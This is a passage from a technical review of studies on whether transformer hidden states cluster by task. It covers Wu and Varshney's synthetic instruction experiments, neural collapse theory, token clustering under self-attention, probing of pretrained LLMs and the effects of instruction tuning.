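The result also concerns instructions the model was trained on. Wu and Varshney attribute some differences between the training subset and the validation set to hard examples in the training subset, which implies that the validation set has few or none. The model could have memorised that "kdkmvs" is an exception without learning any rule about the final letter. Testing for a rule would require changing the final letter in many instructions and withholding some of the altered ones from training.

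### Clusters within clusters

Wu and Varshney repeated the analysis with two finer sets of labels. One set identifies the pattern that the instruction came from, and the other identifies the combination of pattern and mapping. The hidden states cluster by both. The sizes in the validation set are as follows.

| Label | Groups | States per group |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 10 | 31.5 on average |
| Pattern | 21 | 15 |
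| Pattern and mapping | 105 | 3 |

At the finest level, a group contains three prompts with the same input and three instructions from one pattern, such as "kdkmvtB", "rrdB" and "dmvtB". The good scores at this level are unsurprising because these prompts share almost everything. The validation set generally scores better here than the training subset, which Wu and Varshney attribute to the subset's hard examples.

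The paper describes the result as a hierarchy, with smaller clusters inside the task clusters. Part of that hierarchy is built into the labels, because every pattern belongs to exactly one task, so any cluster that contains a single pattern must lie within a single task. The scores for the larger groups are more informative. When k-means divides the same states into only ten clusters, it mostly merges patterns that share a task, although it could have merged prompts that share an input.

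The finer clusters also show that the hidden states keep both the task and some information about the pattern. If the model discarded the wording once it had identified the task, all the prompts for B → C would have the same hidden state. Whether the task, the wording or the coming answer contributes most to the clusters is a separate question.

### Tasks that share mappings

In the main experiment, no two tasks share a mapping, but real tasks often do. For example, naming a country's capital and naming its largest city give the same answer for France, Japan and Egypt, but not for Australia or Canada. Wu and Varshney therefore ran a variant in which similar tasks share three mappings. They gave similar tasks the same task identity, so each identity refers to a family of tasks, and linked different instruction patterns to different members of the family. The architecture and training procedure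 stayed the same.

The hidden states formed clusters by family, and these contained smaller clusters for the individual tasks. Wu and Varshney interpret this as the model placing tasks close together when they rely on shared knowledge.

The clusters by family are good evidence that hidden states group by task, because different patterns have little in common apart from the shared mappings. The smaller clusters are harder to interpret. Each pattern belongs to only one member of the family, so a group of states from one pattern could reflect either the exact task or just the wording. The experiment also complicates the idea of a task cluster, because tasks can be more or less similar. Tasks that share three mappings form one cluster at a coarse level and separate clusters at a finer level, so the number of clusters set for k-means partly determines which grouping it finds.

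In *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Han, Song and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect in a quite different experiment. They trained a transformer on regression problems in which the task determines which of the input's numbers matter. When two tasks relied on overlapping sets of numbers, the hidden states for those tasks remained partly merged even at the end of training.

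### Other widths and random seeds

Wu and Varshney repeated the experiment with narrower and wider models.

| Width of hidden state | Parameters | Training |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 55 thousand | 500 epochs |
| 768 (main experiment) | 23 million | 200 epochs |
| 2,048 | 202 million | not stated separately |

All three models show the same general trends, although the largest has over 3,600 times as many parameters as the smallest. The narrow model learned slowly, so it needed more epochs. It has only 32 dimensions for 50 tasks, so it cannot give each task a direction at right angles to all the others. Clusters still form, so they do not depend on having a separate dimension for every task.

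Three runs with different random seeds also gave consistent results. The scores varied more on the training subset than on the validation set, which Wu and Varshney attribute to unstable learning of the hard examples. This fits the idea that the hard examples are the least securely grouped. Three runs are enough to show that the main trend was not due to chance, but they give only a rough estimate of how much the scores vary. All the models have six layers, and the study doesn't vary the number of tasks.

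### Accuracy starts to rise after a delay

Unlike the clustering scores, task accuracy (the percentage of correct outputs) stays near zero for the first few epochs, then abruptly starts to rise, and later levels off at a high value. The training loss falls throughout, even while accuracy is near zero.

Wu and Varshney hypothesize that the delay occurs because the model must learn to identify tasks before it can learn to solve them. They think it learns to identify tasks as the clusters form, which involves resolving ambiguities such as the hard examples. They present no experiment that tests this order.

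Their curves rule out a strong version of the hypothesis, in which the model finishes sorting the tasks before it begins to solve them. The clustering scores level off only near epoch 51, long after accuracy has started to rise. The model could still have sorted the tasks partly by the time accuracy began to rise, and that may have been enough for it to begin solving them.

The falling loss is weak evidence that the model is learning to identify tasks during the delay, because the model predicts every token in the sequence. In "kdkmvtBC", it can lower its loss by learning that v follows m and t follows v. Even the loss on the output token alone can fall a long way while the model has no information about the task. The table assumes a vocabulary of 60 symbols and equally common tasks.

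| What the model has learned | Loss on the output | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | ln 60 = 4.09 | 1.7% |
| The output is one of the 25 task symbols | ln 25 = 3.22 | 4% |
| Which ten outputs go with this input | ln 10 = 2.30 | 10% |
| The input and the task, with all mappings | 0 | 100% |

So a model could reduce the loss on the output by 44% and still ignore the instruction. If accuracy "around zero" means clearly less than 10%, the model has not even learned which outputs go with each input, and during those epochs it would be learning little more than the grammar of the instructions.

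Plotting the loss on the output separately would help. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) did this in a similar experiment, training an 8-layer transformer on invented biographies and measuring the loss only on tokens that stated a fact, such as a person's birthplace. While accuracy was near zero, this loss plateaued at the level a model would reach by predicting each birthplace according to how common it is, with no information about individuals. The corresponding level in Wu and Varshney's experiment would be about 2.30. A long plateau there would mean that the model had learned the inputs and outputs but was slow to learn the tasks.

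Accuracy can also make gradual learning look sudden, because it counts the right answer only when that answer has the highest probability. If the probability of the right answer rises from 2% to 25% while a wrong answer has 30%, accuracy does not change. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, measured this effect in small GPT-2-style models that learned eight tasks, including copying, sorting and addition. The log-probability of the right answer reached the midpoint of its rise 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy reached 50%. At that midpoint, accuracy was typically between 0% and 15%. This effect probably explains some of the delay in Wu and Varshney's curves.

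### Testing whether identification comes first

The training objective is one reason to expect the model to identify tasks early. At the end of the instruction, the model has to predict the input symbol, and each task uses only 5 of the 25 symbols as inputs. If it is clear where the instruction ends, recognising the task can reduce the loss there from ln 25 = 3.22 to ln 5 = 1.61 before the model has learned any mappings. Attention can then carry the same information to the hidden state at the input symbol.

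This does not help with the hard examples, because a hard task has the same inputs as the original and differs only in its outputs. Hard examples therefore test the hypothesis better than ordinary tasks do. If the hidden states of "kdkmvs" and "kdkmvt" separate well before the model gets their outputs right, the model learns to identify the task before it learns to perform it. If they separate only as the outputs become correct, it learns to do both together. Wu and Varshney have the data for this comparison, but they report no separate curve for the hard examples.

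Another test would be to train two probes at each checkpoint, one to predict the task and one to predict the correct output. The competing explanations differ in when each probe should succeed.

| Explanation | Task probe succeeds | Output probe succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| The model identifies the task first | During the delay | When accuracy rises |
| The model has the answer but cannot yet express it | During the delay | During the delay |
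| Identification and solving develop together | When accuracy rises | When accuracy rises |

The model may encode the right answer before it can output it. In Billa's experiments, probes on the last layer could extract the right answer at checkpoints where the model did not produce it. *Learning to Read Out* compares small language models that differ only in how fast the output matrix $W_U$ learns. When $W_U$ learned faster, the gap between probe and output closed sooner and the final loss changed little. Making the same change to Wu and Varshney's model would show whether the output matrix contributes to the delay.

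To show that the model has worked out the answer, the output probe would have to beat another probe that receives only the labels for the task and the input. A linear probe could do much better than chance even if the hidden state contained the task and the input but the model had not yet combined them. The task allows at most five outputs and the input allows about ten, but on average both would allow only two or three, and the probe could favor these by adding up the two kinds of evidence.

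Probes and clustering scores show when information appears, but not what causes the delay. Finding the cause requires giving the model part of the solution in advance. Zucchet and colleagues saved the attention patterns of a trained model and used them in a new model that learned everything else from scratch. When the patterns came from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found something similar in a one-layer transformer that learned to add neighbouring numbers. Its attention gradually shifted to the relevant numbers while the loss barely moved. When they fixed the embeddings and attention weights at their final values from the start, the rest of the model learned much faster and without a significant plateau. Fixing the feed-forward weights did not help.

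If trained attention patterns also removed the delay in Wu and Varshney's model, the model's main difficulty would be moving information from the instruction to the input symbol. That would support the idea that identifying the task is the slow part, but it wouldn't show that the states have to form clusters, since a scattered arrangement needs the same information. Wu and Varshney also tried task-identity pretraining, which comes closer to an intervention on the clusters and bears on whether grouping helps.

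Han and colleagues provide the best evidence that identification need not come first. Their main experiment used a 12-layer GPT-2-type model and four regression tasks, which the model had to infer from examples in the prompt. Each input had 16 numbers, and each task used a different four of them. The hidden states of one task separated from the rest early in training, as the error on that task dropped abruptly. The hidden states of the other three tasks shared a cluster until their error dropped later, when they separated as well.

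To test whether the clusters affected the model's behavior, Han and colleagues replaced one task's hidden states at layer 5 with the average state of another task. While three tasks still shared a cluster, swapping states among them had no effect or slightly reduced the error, but swapping between clusters raised it sharply. By the end of training, swapping between any two tasks raised the error sharply. The model had thus learned a separate procedure for each cluster it could distinguish, and Han and colleagues conclude that the abilities to identify tasks and to solve them develop together.

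These were regression tasks with examples in the prompt, so symbol mappings with instructions may develop differently. But the swap would be easy to run on Wu and Varshney's checkpoints. For a prompt that ends in B, an experimenter could replace the hidden state for task 1 with the average state for task 2 at the same input, and measure whether the probability of G rises. If identification comes first, the two tasks should form separate clusters for some period before the swap affects that probability.

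## Whether the states are grouped by task, wording or answer

Prompts for the same task often share other features, such as similar wording, the same final input or the same answer, and any of these could bring their hidden states together. A high clustering score against the task labels doesn't show whether the task or one of these other features grouped the states.

The table compares five prompts with "kdkmvtB", which belongs to task 1 and has the answer C. The comparison assumes that task 2 maps D to C.

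| Other prompt | Answer | Similar wording | Same input | Same answer | Same task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r r d B | C | yes (same pattern) | yes | yes | yes |
| k d k m v s B | J | yes | yes | no | no |
| g j l n q B | G | no | yes | no | no |
| g j l n q D | C | no | no | yes | no |
| h p p w A | F | no | no | no | yes |

The bottom row is the most informative. If the hidden state for "hppwA" is near the one for "kdkmvtB", none of the three rival explanations can account for it.

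### Wording and input

Wu and Varshney assign patterns to tasks at random. Similar wording can therefore explain why states cluster by pattern, but not why k-means would merge patterns assigned to the same task.

Even so, grouping by wording alone can score quite well, because the validation set has only about two patterns per task. Suppose the states form tight, equally spaced groups according to one property. Then k-means has to merge these groups into ten clusters, but the distances between them don't favor any particular merger. The table gives the average ARI if the mergers are about equal in size but otherwise random.

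| Property that the states share | Groups | Average ARI against the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | 21 | 0.42 |
| Input | 25 | 0.14 |
| Answer | 25 | 0.14 |
| Input and answer together | 50 | 0.16 |

(The figures assume that nine tasks have two patterns and one has three, and that each symbol is the input in two mappings and the answer in two.)

An ARI of 0.4 on this set would therefore not be evidence of grouping by task. Wu and Varshney describe their late scores as high on all three measures, which presumably means well above 0.4. The hard examples from the training subset add evidence against this rival explanation.

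The input is the easiest rival to exclude, because the layer-0 score hardly changes while the scores of the higher layers rise.

### The answer

The hard examples don't rule out the third rival explanation, that the model groups states purely by the upcoming answer. Their new task keeps the inputs but changes the outputs, so "kdkmvtB" and "kdkmvsB" differ in answer as well as task, and grouping by either would separate them.

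How far the answer gives away the task depends on how many tasks the test covers. With 250 mappings and 25 symbols, each symbol is the answer in ten mappings on average. The five tasks in the training subset have only 25 mappings, one per symbol, so the answer could in principle identify the task outright. In practice random draws repeat some symbols and miss others. If the five outputs of a task all differ, a symbol is absent from all of $T$ tasks with probability $0.8^T$, which leaves about $25(1 - 0.8^T)$ distinct answers. A grouping by answer can assign each of them to only one task, so the share of prompts it places correctly is at most about

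$$\frac{25\,(1 - 0.8^T)}{5T}.$$

| Tasks in the test | Mappings | Mappings per symbol | Highest share placed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 250 | 10 | 10% |
| 10 (validation set) | 50 | 2 | 45% |
| 5 (training subset) | 25 | 1 | 67% |

These ceilings assume that every task has the same number of prompts. If the number of patterns per task is equally likely to be anything from one to six, the ceilings rise to about 56% for ten tasks and 75% for five. K-means would reach them only if it merged the answers in the way that best matches the tasks. Wu and Varshney call the late F1 on the training subset "significantly high". If that means well above 0.75, answers alone can hardly explain it, although an unusual draw of five tasks could raise the ceiling.

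A more serious rival explanation is that the states are grouped by input and answer together. No two tasks share a mapping, so the pair B and C occurs only in task 1. A hidden state that encoded just this pair would identify the task perfectly with no separate task information. All ten nearest neighbours of an unseen prompt could then come from its own mapping, and the nearest-neighbour percentage would be 100. The k-means scores are better evidence here. Merging the 50 mappings at random would give an ARI of only 0.16, so something must bring the five mappings of a task together. The variant in which similar tasks share three mappings doesn't rule out this explanation, because many prompts from different tasks in a family then have the same input and answer.

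A direct control would leave out every pair of prompts that shares an answer. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, used such a control to test whether hidden states reflected more than the output label. Adapted to Wu and Varshney's data, it would compare two sets of pairs:

$$\Delta = \operatorname*{mean}_{(i,j) \in D_+} h_i \cdot h_j \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{(i,j) \in D_0} h_i \cdot h_j$$

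The two strings in each $D_+$ pair, such as "kdkmvtB" and "hppwA", share a task but differ in pattern, input and answer. Those in each $D_0$ pair differ in all four. A clearly positive $\Delta$ would therefore show grouping by task that a shared pattern, input or answer within a pair could not explain. Wu and Varshney could compute $\Delta$ at every layer and epoch from the hidden states they already collected, but they report only scores over all pairs.

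Another option is to change the data so that five tasks use the same five inputs and the same five outputs, paired differently in each task. Neither the input nor the answer alone would then carry information about the task.

### Why training might produce groups

The training loss gives some indication of which grouping to expect. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, writes the loss on a single prediction as a function of the last hidden state $h$ and the rows $w_v$ of the output matrix $W$. Leaving out the rescaling step, it is

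$$\ell = -w_y \cdot h + \log \sum_v e^{w_v \cdot h},$$

where $y$ is the correct token. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h} = W^\top (p - \mathbf{y}),$$

with $p$ the predicted probabilities and $\mathbf{y}$ a vector that has a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere. Lowering the loss means moving $h$ in the opposite direction, $w_y - \sum_v p_v w_v$, towards the row of the correct answer and away from the average of the rows the model currently predicts.

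At the last layer, the loss therefore directly pushes states to group by answer. Two states with the same correct answer and similar predictions get nearly the same push, whatever their tasks. The states for "kdkmvtB" and "hppwA" share a task, but the loss pushes one towards the row for C and the other towards the row for F.

Earlier layers face a different requirement. Since B has a different answer in each task, they have to add something from the instruction that separates these cases. Abrahao proves a minimum for how far apart the final states must then be. Take contexts that are followed by one of two tokens, and let $q$ be the model's probability for the first token rather than the second, $\bar{q}$ its average, and $I$ the information that the context gives about the choice. If the rows of the two tokens are at most $R$ apart, the mean squared distance $D$ of the states from their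 mean satisfies

$$D \ge \frac{16\,\bar{q}(1 - \bar{q})}{R^2}\, I.$$

For prompts that end in B, with C and G equally common and the model nearly certain each time, $I$ is close to $\ln 2$ and the minimum is about $2.8/R^2$. The states must spread out to meet this bound, but a scattered arrangement can meet it as well as a clustered one.

The gradient can still favour task groups indirectly, because training changes weights and many prompts share each weight. Suppose attention adds the same vector $e_P$ to the state for every instruction from pattern $P$, whatever the input. The push on $e_P$ is then the sum over the task's five mappings,

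$$\sum_{x} \Big( w_{f(x)} - \sum_v p_v w_v \Big).$$

For both patterns of task 1, this sum contains the rows for F, C, H, A and K. Early in training, when the predictions for all prompts are similar, the two patterns get nearly the same update, while a pattern from task 2 gets a different one. So the gradient that moves the finished state towards an answer also moves the instruction's contribution towards its task.

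At first, though, the loss separates tasks only by their sets of answers, because two tasks with the same five answers get the same push even if they pair those answers with different inputs.

Zhao and colleagues analyse a model much like this one, which adds up one vector per input token and rescales the sum to a fixed length. They prove that, under some assumptions about the starting weights, the first training step shifts the similarities between states towards the structure the inputs share.

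However, the pull towards answers and the need for task information don't guarantee clusters. Wu and Varshney's 7,300 training sequences come from about 146 patterns. A network could give each pattern its own code, with all the codes equally far apart, and store an answer for each of the 730 combinations of pattern and input. It would make no mistakes on the training data, yet its codes would not be grouped by task. A network that first assigns each pattern to a task has only 146 assignments and 250 mappings to store. This smaller amount of storage is a reason to expect task clusters, but it doesn't prove that training will produce them.

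### Neural collapse

There is a well-developed theory of grouping by answer. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described a pattern in image classifiers that they named neural collapse. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list its four parts, which appear when training continues long after a network has stopped making errors:

- The last-layer states of each class shrink to their class mean.
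- The class means, measured from their overall average, have equal lengths and equal angles between them. With $C$ classes, the cosine of each angle is $-1/(C-1)$.
- Each class mean lines up with the row of the output matrix for its class.
- The network's choice is the class with the nearest mean.

In a language model the classes are next tokens. Complete collapse would give "kdkmvtB" and "gjlnqD" the same final state, because the answer to both is C, and would put "hppwA" as far from them as any other prompt whose answer isn't C. No trace of the task would remain, and the ARI for the validation set would fall to about 0.14.

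Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) prove in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* that the lowest-loss solutions for deep transformers with a penalty on large weights are approximately collapsed, and become more tightly collapsed as depth grows. The proof assumes that all classes are equally common, and training may not reach these solutions.

Wu and Papyan point out that ordinary language modelling breaks the usual conditions for collapse. There are more tokens than dimensions, some tokens are far more common than others, the same context can have several continuations, and training stops early. The prediction at the input token in Wu and Varshney's experiment comes much closer to meeting these conditions, with 25 possible answers, 768 dimensions and only one correct output for each prompt. Yet the higher layers had high scores for task and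 pattern late in training. Complete collapse would have erased both, so those layers can't have collapsed completely by then.

Wu and Papyan looked for neural collapse in 230 small models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. States followed by the same token were closer together, relative to the distances between groups for different tokens, in models that were larger and trained for longer. This tighter grouping correlated with better predictions on unseen text, but the groups were defined by token, so the correlation isn't evidence about whether grouping by task helps.

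Larger models are also far from collapse. Abrahao measured hidden states at the second-to-last layer of 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In 13 of them, 79% to 91% of the variance was among states with the same next token. In GPT-2 XL, the figure was 69%. The same token can follow very different contexts in ordinary text, so this variance may not reflect tasks, but the states could still carry plenty of task information as well as the answer.

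### Shared structure before collapse

Grouping by a shared property can also come first and fade later. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, small transformers received a random ID, a colour such as "dark red" and a shape such as "small circle", and had to output the combined label, "red circle". Two basic colours and four basic shapes made eight labels, and each basic colour and shape had three variants. "Dark red" and "light red" are separate tokens, related only because they lead to the same label when paired with the same shape. They correspond closely to two instruction patterns for one task, with the shape as the input and the label as the answer.

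Early in training, states that shared a colour or a shape were closer together even when their labels differed. This structure later weakened as the states moved towards the equal spacing that neural collapse predicts. Both the early structure and the later move towards equal spacing were strongest in the largest models. Training on two more complicated artificial languages produced the same general sequence, though some of the early structure remained.

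These results make it plausible that Wu and Varshney's model groups states by task without task labels, but they also suggest that the groups might not last. The task clusters held steady for about 150 epochs after the early-stopping point, whereas Zhao and colleagues trained for 10,000. The two figures are not directly comparable, because an epoch in the colour experiment was a single weight update, but a longer run of Wu and Varshney's model could still end in collapse.

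The answer-based structure was generally strongest near the output, while the shared structure could still be visible in earlier layers. A study of task clusters should therefore report $\Delta$ for each layer.

The theory of collapse does predict grouping by task at one position, the last letter of the instruction. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) analyzes a simplified model where the states can take any value. It proves that, as the penalty on large values shrinks to zero, there is an optimal solution in which the states of contexts with the same set of possible next tokens point in the same direction. Each training instruction in Wu and Varshney's data appears with all five inputs of its task, so at the last letter of "kdkmvt" the possible next tokens are A, B, C, D and E. Other instructions for task 1 have the same five, and attention could carry this common direction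 to the input token.

Two cases complicate this. When an instruction is also the beginning of a longer one, the set includes further letters and depends on the pattern. A hard example has the same inputs as its original, so under the theory their states would be grouped together at this position. Measuring the states at the last letter of the instruction, which Wu and Varshney's analysis leaves out, would test both predictions.

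### Clustering of tokens within one prompt

Another body of theory also uses the word "clustering" for transformers, but it compares different hidden states. Wu and Varshney compare the hidden state at one position, the input token, across prompts. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) studies whether the states at different positions in a single prompt converge from layer to layer. For the prompt "kdkmvtB", the question is whether the seven states for k, d, k, m, v, t and B move closer together.

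The theory treats tokens as particles and depth as time. In the simplest version, every weight matrix is the identity and the states stay on a sphere. With a causal mask,

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = P_{x_i}\Big( \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j \Big), \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta x_i \cdot x_j}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{\beta x_i \cdot x_l}},$$

where $P_{x_i}$ removes the part of the movement that would change the length of $x_i$. Each state moves towards the states it attends to, and it attends most to those already nearby. *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023) collects results that show convergence after enough layers. The tokens may first spend a long time in several separate clusters, as Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, describes.

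*Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) extends the theory to the causal mask. In two dimensions, certain tokens hardly move and seem to act as cluster centres, though the paper proves convergence to them only when they are held fixed. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) partly confirms the earlier paper's conjecture that, for some weights, the tokens end up in two clusters.

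None of these results predicts task clusters. In the equation above, the first token attends only to itself and never moves. If the other tokens in a prompt converged to it, prompts would be grouped by their first letter. For example, "kdkmvt" and "kdkmvs" would have the same final state. A model that answers correctly has to avoid this convergence, because the final state would no longer contain the rest of the input.

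Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi (2026), in *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers*, show mathematically how training can counteract the convergence. In their simplified transformer, only the feed-forward part learns. The tokens cluster in the early layers and stay clustered through the middle ones, but they can separate again near the final layers. A single gradient step is enough to produce this separation. In real transformers, many but not all of the tokens in a sequence become aligned, according to *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025).

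## Natural instructions in trained language models

Wu and Varshney also looked for task clusters in five open language models pretrained on ordinary text. They used 16 word-level tasks from Hendel and colleagues. In six tasks, the model translates a word between English and French, Spanish or Italian. In another six, it changes an English word, for example from singular to plural. In the remaining four, it gives a fact, such as a country's capital or a person's native language.

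Each task has one seed description, such as "Given a word in French, translate to English". Wu and Varshney asked ChatGPT to rewrite each seed in 50 ways and combined the rewrites with ten single-word inputs per task. That would make 8,000 prompts, but the paper reports 8,800. For each model, they clustered the hidden states at the layer with the best F1 for the three task categories. The table gives the F1 at that layer for three sets of labels.

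| Model | Category (3 groups) | Task (16 groups) | Task and input word (160 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa-7B | 0.959 | 0.571 | 0.940 |
| LLaMa-13B | 0.953 | 0.546 | 0.936 |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.887 | 0.652 | 0.465 |
| LLaMa-2-7B-Instruct | 0.917 | 0.563 | 0.932 |
| Instruct-GPT-J-6B | 0.907 | 0.471 | 0.170 |

Wu and Varshney's "task" labels are these three categories, so the score of 0.959 shows that LLaMa-7B separates translation, linguistic and factual prompts, but not that it separates the 16 tasks. The middle column, labeled "distribution", comes closer to testing that, because each task has only one seed description and so each distribution corresponds to one task. Its scores are much lower.

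The five models' ARI scores against the 16 tasks range from 0.290 to 0.485. These may underestimate how well the models group states by task, because the best layer for three categories need not be the best for 16 tasks. Grouping by category alone would not explain the scores. If the states formed a tight group for each task and input word, and k-means merged these 160 groups into 16 equal clusters at random within each category, the ARI would average only about 0.21. The states for a task's ten inputs are therefore grouped together to some extent, but perhaps only because the inputs are alike. For example, all the inputs for French-to-English translation are French words.

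At the finest level, the LLaMa models score above 0.93 and the GPT-J models fail. Prompts in each group share a task, input and answer, and differ only in how the instruction is worded, so in the GPT-J models the differences due to wording are probably large compared with the differences between groups. The high LLaMa scores are less impressive than they look, because the hidden state is measured at the input word. If each input word occurred in only one task, the word embeddings alone would sort the prompts into all 160 groups. Wu and Varshney report no layer-0 baseline for these models.

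### Clues in the inputs and the wording

Unlike the synthetic tasks, which shared their inputs, these tasks have inputs that strongly indicate their category. The factual tasks take names of places or people, the linguistic tasks take ordinary English words, and half of the translation tasks take foreign words. Only the three tasks that translate out of English have inputs that resemble those of another category. Clustering by these three kinds of input would put 13 of the 16 tasks in the right category, with an ARI of about 0.55. The five models score higher, between 0.697 and 0.872, so the instruction very likely contributes to the grouping too.

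Shared wording could account for that contribution. All six translation seeds contain "translate to", all six linguistic seeds begin with "Given an English", and all four factual seeds begin with "Given a name of". ChatGPT's versions vary more, but it is hard to ask for a translation without using "translate" or a close synonym. Hidden states could therefore group by category even if they reflected only the instruction's vocabulary.

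The hard examples in the synthetic data addressed this problem, and the natural tasks include similar ones. Requests to translate an English word into French and into Spanish differ by only one word. But these tasks belong to the same category, so the headline score rises when a model merges their hidden states. A better test would use the same ten English words in all three tasks that translate out of English and measure whether the tasks' states separate. The same test would work for the three tasks that change the form of an English verb.

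### Newer models

The five models in the table date from 2021 to 2023. *Task-conditioned probing of instruction-tuned multimodal LLMs* (2025) tests the wording explanation more directly, in models that also process video. It compares the clusters of hidden states with two sets of labels, one based on task type and the other on how similar the instructions are in meaning. The ARI was higher for the task labels, and the difference grew with depth.

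The paper also uses a Mantel test to check whether instructions closer in meaning are also closer in hidden-state space. The test correlates the two tables of distances between instructions, then shuffles the instructions in one table to show how large a correlation can arise by chance. It found no significant association at any layer. If the set of instructions was small, this would be weak evidence against an association, because the test could easily miss a real one. The paper gives more weight to the ARI than to the silhouette score, so its main result concerns whether the groups match the tasks, not how tight they are.

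*ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) finds a similar change with depth in Qwen3.5-27B, a reasoning model. Its tasks are puzzles in which the model has to work out how to transform a coloured grid. In early layers, the hidden states for puzzles with similar grid layouts lie close together. In later layers, the hidden states group more strongly by the action that the puzzle requires. Gemma4-31B and GPT-OSS-120B show similar trends. Like the wording of an instruction, a grid's layout is a surface feature that doesn't determine the answer. But these prompts contain grids rather than natural instructions, so the parallel may not hold.

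Li and colleagues trained a linear probe that addresses the other weakness of the five-model table, its coarse labels. The probe distinguished 14 individual tasks, including antonyms and translation into French, in Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, and the main findings also held in Qwen3 models. However, this result shows only that the task can be read from the hidden states. Because the prompts consisted of examples, even a probe that detects only the language could easily identify the translation task from its French answers.

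*Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) examines hidden states at the last token of the instruction, before the input appears. A linear boundary could separate the states for paraphrases of one task from those for another. The causal mask prevents the input from affecting these states, which rules out one rival explanation for Wu and Varshney's scores. Shared wording remains a possible explanation, because paraphrases of one task tend to have words in common.

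### What instruction tuning changes

Wu and Varshney conclude that clusters appear with or without instruction tuning. Their table compares only one model, GPT-J-6B, with its own tuned version, Instruct-GPT-J-6B. The tuned version scores slightly higher on categories and much lower on the finer labels, but the best layer may differ between the two models.

In *Layer by Layer*, Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024) give a more detailed account for Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. They tuned one copy of the model on more than 60 datasets from the Flan collection, which cover twelve types of task and come with ten instruction templates each. For comparison, they tuned a specialist copy on each dataset alone. They tuned all copies with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

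The comparison uses a similarity measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). For one task, let the rows of $Y$ be the last-token states of the general model for $n$ prompts, and the rows of $Z$ the specialist's states for the same prompts. After subtracting the mean row from each matrix,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(Y, Z) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(YY^\top ZZ^\top)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(YY^\top YY^\top)\,\operatorname{tr}(ZZ^\top ZZ^\top)}}.$$

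The matrix $YY^\top$ contains the dot product of the hidden states for every pair of prompts, so the CKA is high when both models place the same prompts close together. Rotating all the states or multiplying them by a constant doesn't change the CKA.

Before instruction tuning, the similarity to the specialists generally fell from layer to layer and varied widely between tasks. It stayed high for sentiment analysis and for questions without a supporting text, but was low for translation, summarisation and reading comprehension. Zhao, Ziser and Cohen conclude that pretraining alone had not encoded the last three tasks well. They divide the tuned model's layers into three groups.

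| Layers | Similarity to the specialists after tuning | Name |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | Lower than before tuning for many tasks | Shared |
| 10–15 | High for every task | Transition |
| 16–32 | Still high, to a lesser extent | Refinement |

The researchers interpret the drop in the first nine layers as a shift towards general features that serve many tasks. Another possible reason is that the general model trained for up to 100,000 steps and the specialists for at most 10,000, so the general model's early layers had more time to drift from those of the specialists. Longer training explains the middle layers less easily, because tuning brought the general model closer to the specialists there.

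CKA does not measure grouping by task. It subtracts the mean, which removes the position of the task as a whole, so moving all the translation states by the same vector, even onto the summarisation states, would leave the CKA for translation unchanged. The evidence about grouping comes from t-SNE plots of the twelve task types. At layer 1, the plots for the original and tuned models look alike. From layers 10 to 15, the tuned model forms more distinct clusters than the original, and they become even clearer in the layers above. These are again broad types of task, and the datasets differ in their texts as well as their instructions. But both models received the same prompts, so the texts alone cannot explain why the clusters are more distinct after tuning.

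Tuning does not seem to simplify the clusters internally. Zhao, Ziser and Cohen counted the directions needed to account for 99% of the variance within a task. From the transition layers onwards, the count was higher in the tuned model than in the original. It would probably have fallen if tuning had reduced each task's cluster to a point plus a little noise along a few directions.

The researchers repeated the comparison on seven tasks left out of the tuning data, including maths problems and word sense disambiguation. In the lower layers, up to layer 12, the original model was slightly closer to the specialists on several tasks. In higher layers, the tuned model became equally close and then closer. However, the similarity varied so much between tasks that the researchers could not identify transition layers, and they state that their division of the layers does not generalise to unseen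 tasks. The high similarity at layers 10 to 15 thus depends on training on the specific task. The study covers one model at one size, and full tuning might change the states more than LoRA does.

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports instead that tuning changes the hidden states more in later layers than in middle ones. It also reports that exchanging early or late blocks of layers between a base model and its tuned version reduced performance, while exchanging middle blocks did little harm and occasionally helped slightly. The two studies can both be right because they measure different things, and a layer may move only a short distance from the base model and still become much more like a specialist. But the exchange results make it harder to argue that the tuned model's skill at its tasks is located in the middle layers.

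Tuning may also change how later layers use existing task information. *Patches of Nonlinearity* reports that a pretrained model can build the same task-specific states as a tuned one at the end of the instruction, but that instruction tuning is needed before these states select the computation that carries out the task. If so, a clustering score could stay the same while the model's ability to follow instructions improves greatly.

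### Instructions compared with examples

A model can infer the task of naming a country's capital from an instruction or from examples such as "Japan: Tokyo". If its hidden states represent the task itself, the two kinds of prompt should lead to similar states even though their texts share almost nothing. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, looked for this similarity using function vectors, which are task vectors built from the outputs of selected attention heads.

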